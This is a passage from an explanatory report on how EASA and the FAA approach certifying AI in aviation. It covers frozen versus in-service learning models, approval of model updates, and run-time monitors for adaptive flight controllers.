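When existing rules do not cover a new feature, EASA can write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that design, and record the agreed way of meeting it in a certification review item. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) noted that the agency was already applying the guidance in its concept papers to projects in this way. So although the guidance is not generally binding, it can become a requirement for a particular applicant.

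NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is the first step towards general rules. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The Act requires EASA to build these into aviation law. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework for Levels 1 and 2 that covers supervised and unsupervised learning. A further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's list of regulations to amend includes those on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services, aerodromes and drone traffic.

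Proposed Issue 03 goes further than the proposed rules. According to EASA (2026), it adds coverage of Level 3, of reinforcement learning, and of symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stored knowledge. For Level 3, the draft replaces the person who monitors the system constantly with either a remote person who responds to alerts or an independent "operational oversight system" that monitors it. EASA calls this issue the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. It is still a draft, so the final version may differ from the one developers design to today.

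### The FAA's project-by-project method

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles instead of objectives. Developers should use existing aviation rules and methods except where these prove inadequate, start with low-risk uses, and rely on industry standards where they can. The FAA wants developers to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI adds a new risk. The roadmap leaves out ethics except where it affects safety. A system that monitors pilots' health, for example, must work equally well for pilots of every ethnicity.

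The details come from issue papers, in which the FAA and an applicant settle a new certification question. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins deliberately chose an easy trial, a DAL D function whose advice the pilot can ignore.

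Collins first gave the FAA a paper that described the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results. The two then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. That is a real step, because an authority has accepted a method for a neural network. But the approval covers the method, and it does not by itself certify a product. The case is also easier than most, since engineers can check the network against the algorithm it replaces. (Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins.)

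Later guidance from the FAA is harder to trace. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency expected in 2024 to issue a policy statement by about the end of that year that would tell applicants to disclose their use of AI early. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but it would not include a policy that was already final. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

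The FAA uses issue papers to answer one applicant at a time, so the next may have to start again. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the agency to define when a question warrants an issue paper and to report its progress in turning recurring answers into stable policy. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that Congress was considering bipartisan legislation of this kind for air taxis and similar aircraft.

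### Where the authorities differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach "top-down, standards-first" and the FAA's "bottom-up, applications-first". Under EASA's approach, developers learn early what evidence to collect, but EASA set some objectives before anyone knew how to meet them. The FAA's approach produces only objectives that at least one applicant could meet, but developers with unusual designs have little guidance for planning.

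They also disagree about language. EASA writes of human-AI teaming and shared goals. The FAA holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because a pilot who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a person would. A developer who follows EASA at Level 2B has to show that the pilot and the system share an understanding of the situation, but might have to present the same evidence to the FAA as ordinary evidence about displays, modes and alerts.

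The difference may be smaller in practice, because EASA also settles its first cases individually and both authorities want to begin with frozen models in less critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose companies sell on both sides of the Atlantic, want the two regulatory systems to be either harmonised or able to coexist.

A shared standard would help, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE have been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983. The initial version is meant for models trained offline by supervised learning, which matches EASA's starting limits. Until both authorities recognise a published version, a developer who follows the draft has to persuade each of them that doing so is enough. Even with that recognition, the standard would not cover systems that learn in service.

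### Waiting for the first approval

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). The best-documented candidate was Daedalean's traffic detector, which had one version for aeroplanes (PilotEye) and another for helicopters. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported in June that Daedalean was seeking DAL C for both versions, with the FAA and EASA working in parallel, and expected certification by the end of the year.

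By then the authorities had completed two of their four audits. These normally cover planning, development, verification and the final product, in that order, so the authorities had probably not yet audited the test evidence. In October 2025, AOPA said PilotEye was still going through certification. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later mentioned a traffic detection system "potentially certified early in 2026". Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* suggested that a system that warns pilots of a possible runway overrun might be certified first.

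No approval of the traffic detector has been confirmed. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the agency's recent AI work without mentioning one, and describes assistance to aircrew as something developers are exploring. The date of any approval is unclear, but the detector is expected to supplement existing traffic equipment and the pilot's own lookout, at DAL C, with a frozen model and continuous safety assessment in service. If the authorities approve it on those terms, the decision will be a useful precedent for other cameras that advise a pilot. It would be much less useful for a detector that steers the aircraft, and less useful still for one that retrains itself.

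### What the texts say about learning in service

Among regulators, the FAA most directly addresses systems that keep learning. It calls them "learning" systems, to distinguish them from "learned" systems, whose models are frozen. It avoids the common terms "online" and "offline" because readers might think "online" means connected to the internet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning systems may adapt in a way that "degrades performance, ultimately weakening their original safety profile". The FAA wants separate assurance methods for learning systems and will approve frozen models first.

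EASA's starting limits require offline training, which excludes learning in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA's guidance concentrates on a static model under configuration control, meaning the developer always knows exactly which version is installed. EASA's public summaries of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 do not mention models that change themselves. In its September paper, EASA asks how an organisation manages model updates and detects declining performance, questions that fit a model that people change.

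The addition of reinforcement learning to Proposed Issue 03 does not mean that EASA is ready to accept learning in flight. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model, and the training can end before the model enters service. A developer can train an agent by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, and the installed agent is then a learned system like any other.

None of this permanently bans learning systems, and an applicant could still propose one through a special condition or an issue paper. But the strongest case for in-flight learning is a controller that keeps a damaged airliner flying, and it would break two of EASA's starting limits because it learns in service and its failure could be catastrophic, which normally means DAL A.

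### Freezing the model and approving each version

A developer can avoid the problem by doing all the learning on the ground. In an interview with Alex Scerri, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur said that the company verifies its algorithm on separate data and then locks it. The company can improve the algorithm with new data and load the new version into the aircraft as a periodic update. He said that Daedalean might one day use data from its customers' flights but was not doing so yet. The two authorities' starting positions are consistent with this approach.

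Each version needs its own performance tests and a check of the installed model. If the hardware or the development environment has changed, the developer must also work out which earlier evidence still holds. The developer should also compare the new version's answers with the old one's, to warn users of new mistakes. Whether the method is practical depends on how much testing must be repeated. If each version of a sign detector needed 15,000 faultless approaches, four versions a year would need 60,000.

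Delay is also a safety risk. Suppose a known weakness causes one missed aircraft per 1,000 flight hours in a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year. If approval of the corrected version takes six months, the fleet will have about 100 more misses in that time. An authority can shorten the wait by accepting less evidence, but that raises the risk of approving a correction that introduces a worse weakness.

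Those drawbacks are probably acceptable for a detector. They are irrelevant for an adaptive controller, which has to adjust during the flight because a later update cannot help a crew whose tail surface has just jammed.

### Approving a range of change in advance

An authority could instead approve many versions at once. For a controller, it might approve every gain between two limits. For a detector, it might approve a plan that fixes where new data come from, how the developer retrains the model and which tests an update must pass. Wilkinson and colleagues support the first approach and recommend deriving limits on learning from a safety case. Similarly, under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, even if the system continues to learn. This provision applies to assessment under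 the Act, so an aircraft would still need aviation approval.

The developer must show that every permitted setting is safe in every condition within the ODD, and that moving between settings is safe too. This is demanding. In the simple aircraft model from the stability proofs, the stable gains ran from 2 to about 14.5 with mild damage and from 8 to about 11 with severe damage, so only gains from 8 to about 11 are safe throughout.

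But a fixed gain of 10 would also be safe throughout, without any learning. The most serious objection to approving a range is that if every setting in it is safe in all the listed conditions, the aircraft does not need learning to survive them. Learning could still improve accuracy or comfort, which may be worthwhile in service. To survive damage that no single setting can handle, the controller must be free to use settings that would be dangerous in other conditions, and the developer must then prove that it will choose correctly.

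A retraining plan has a different weakness, in that it automates the retraining but still depends on human judgement. The developer cannot keep reusing the same test images, so someone independent would have to keep supplying new, correctly labelled ones.

### Confining the learning behind a monitor

Run-time assurance suits a learning system because the verified monitor stays the same while the software it monitors changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods that may become acceptable to EASA, and the independent oversight system in Proposed Issue 03 is based on similar reasoning.

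The developer needs evidence about the monitor, its sensors and the fallback, at the assurance level that the hazard requires. EASA's current position is that being part of a larger system does not automatically lower the level required of the learning component. To justify a lower level, the safety assessment would have to show that the monitor prevents the component's failures from causing the accident.

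Some evidence about the learning system remains necessary as well, because no monitor is perfect. Suppose the monitor fails once in 10,000 times that it is needed, the best that British nuclear guidance would allow anyone to claim for safety-critical software. If the learning system needs rescuing once in ten hours, the rate of dangerous failures is

10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

That is low enough for a major failure but 10,000 times too high for a catastrophic one. To reach 10⁻⁹, the learning system must need rescuing no more than once in 100,000 hours, and showing this from experience would take about 300,000 hours without a rescue. A very simple monitor might justify a better figure than one in 10,000. But the rate of rescues can rise as the system learns, so the operator would have to track it for as long as the aircraft flies.

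The hardest case is again the damaged aircraft, which has no safe fallback if only the learning controller can fly it. A developer could keep the learning controller switched off until the ordinary controller has clearly failed. The learning controller would then be compared with almost certain loss of the aircraft, which is a much easier standard to meet. The remaining danger is switching it on in a healthy aircraft, which must almost never happen. The device that switches it on could be conventional software with fixed rules, which an authority could assess under DO-178C.
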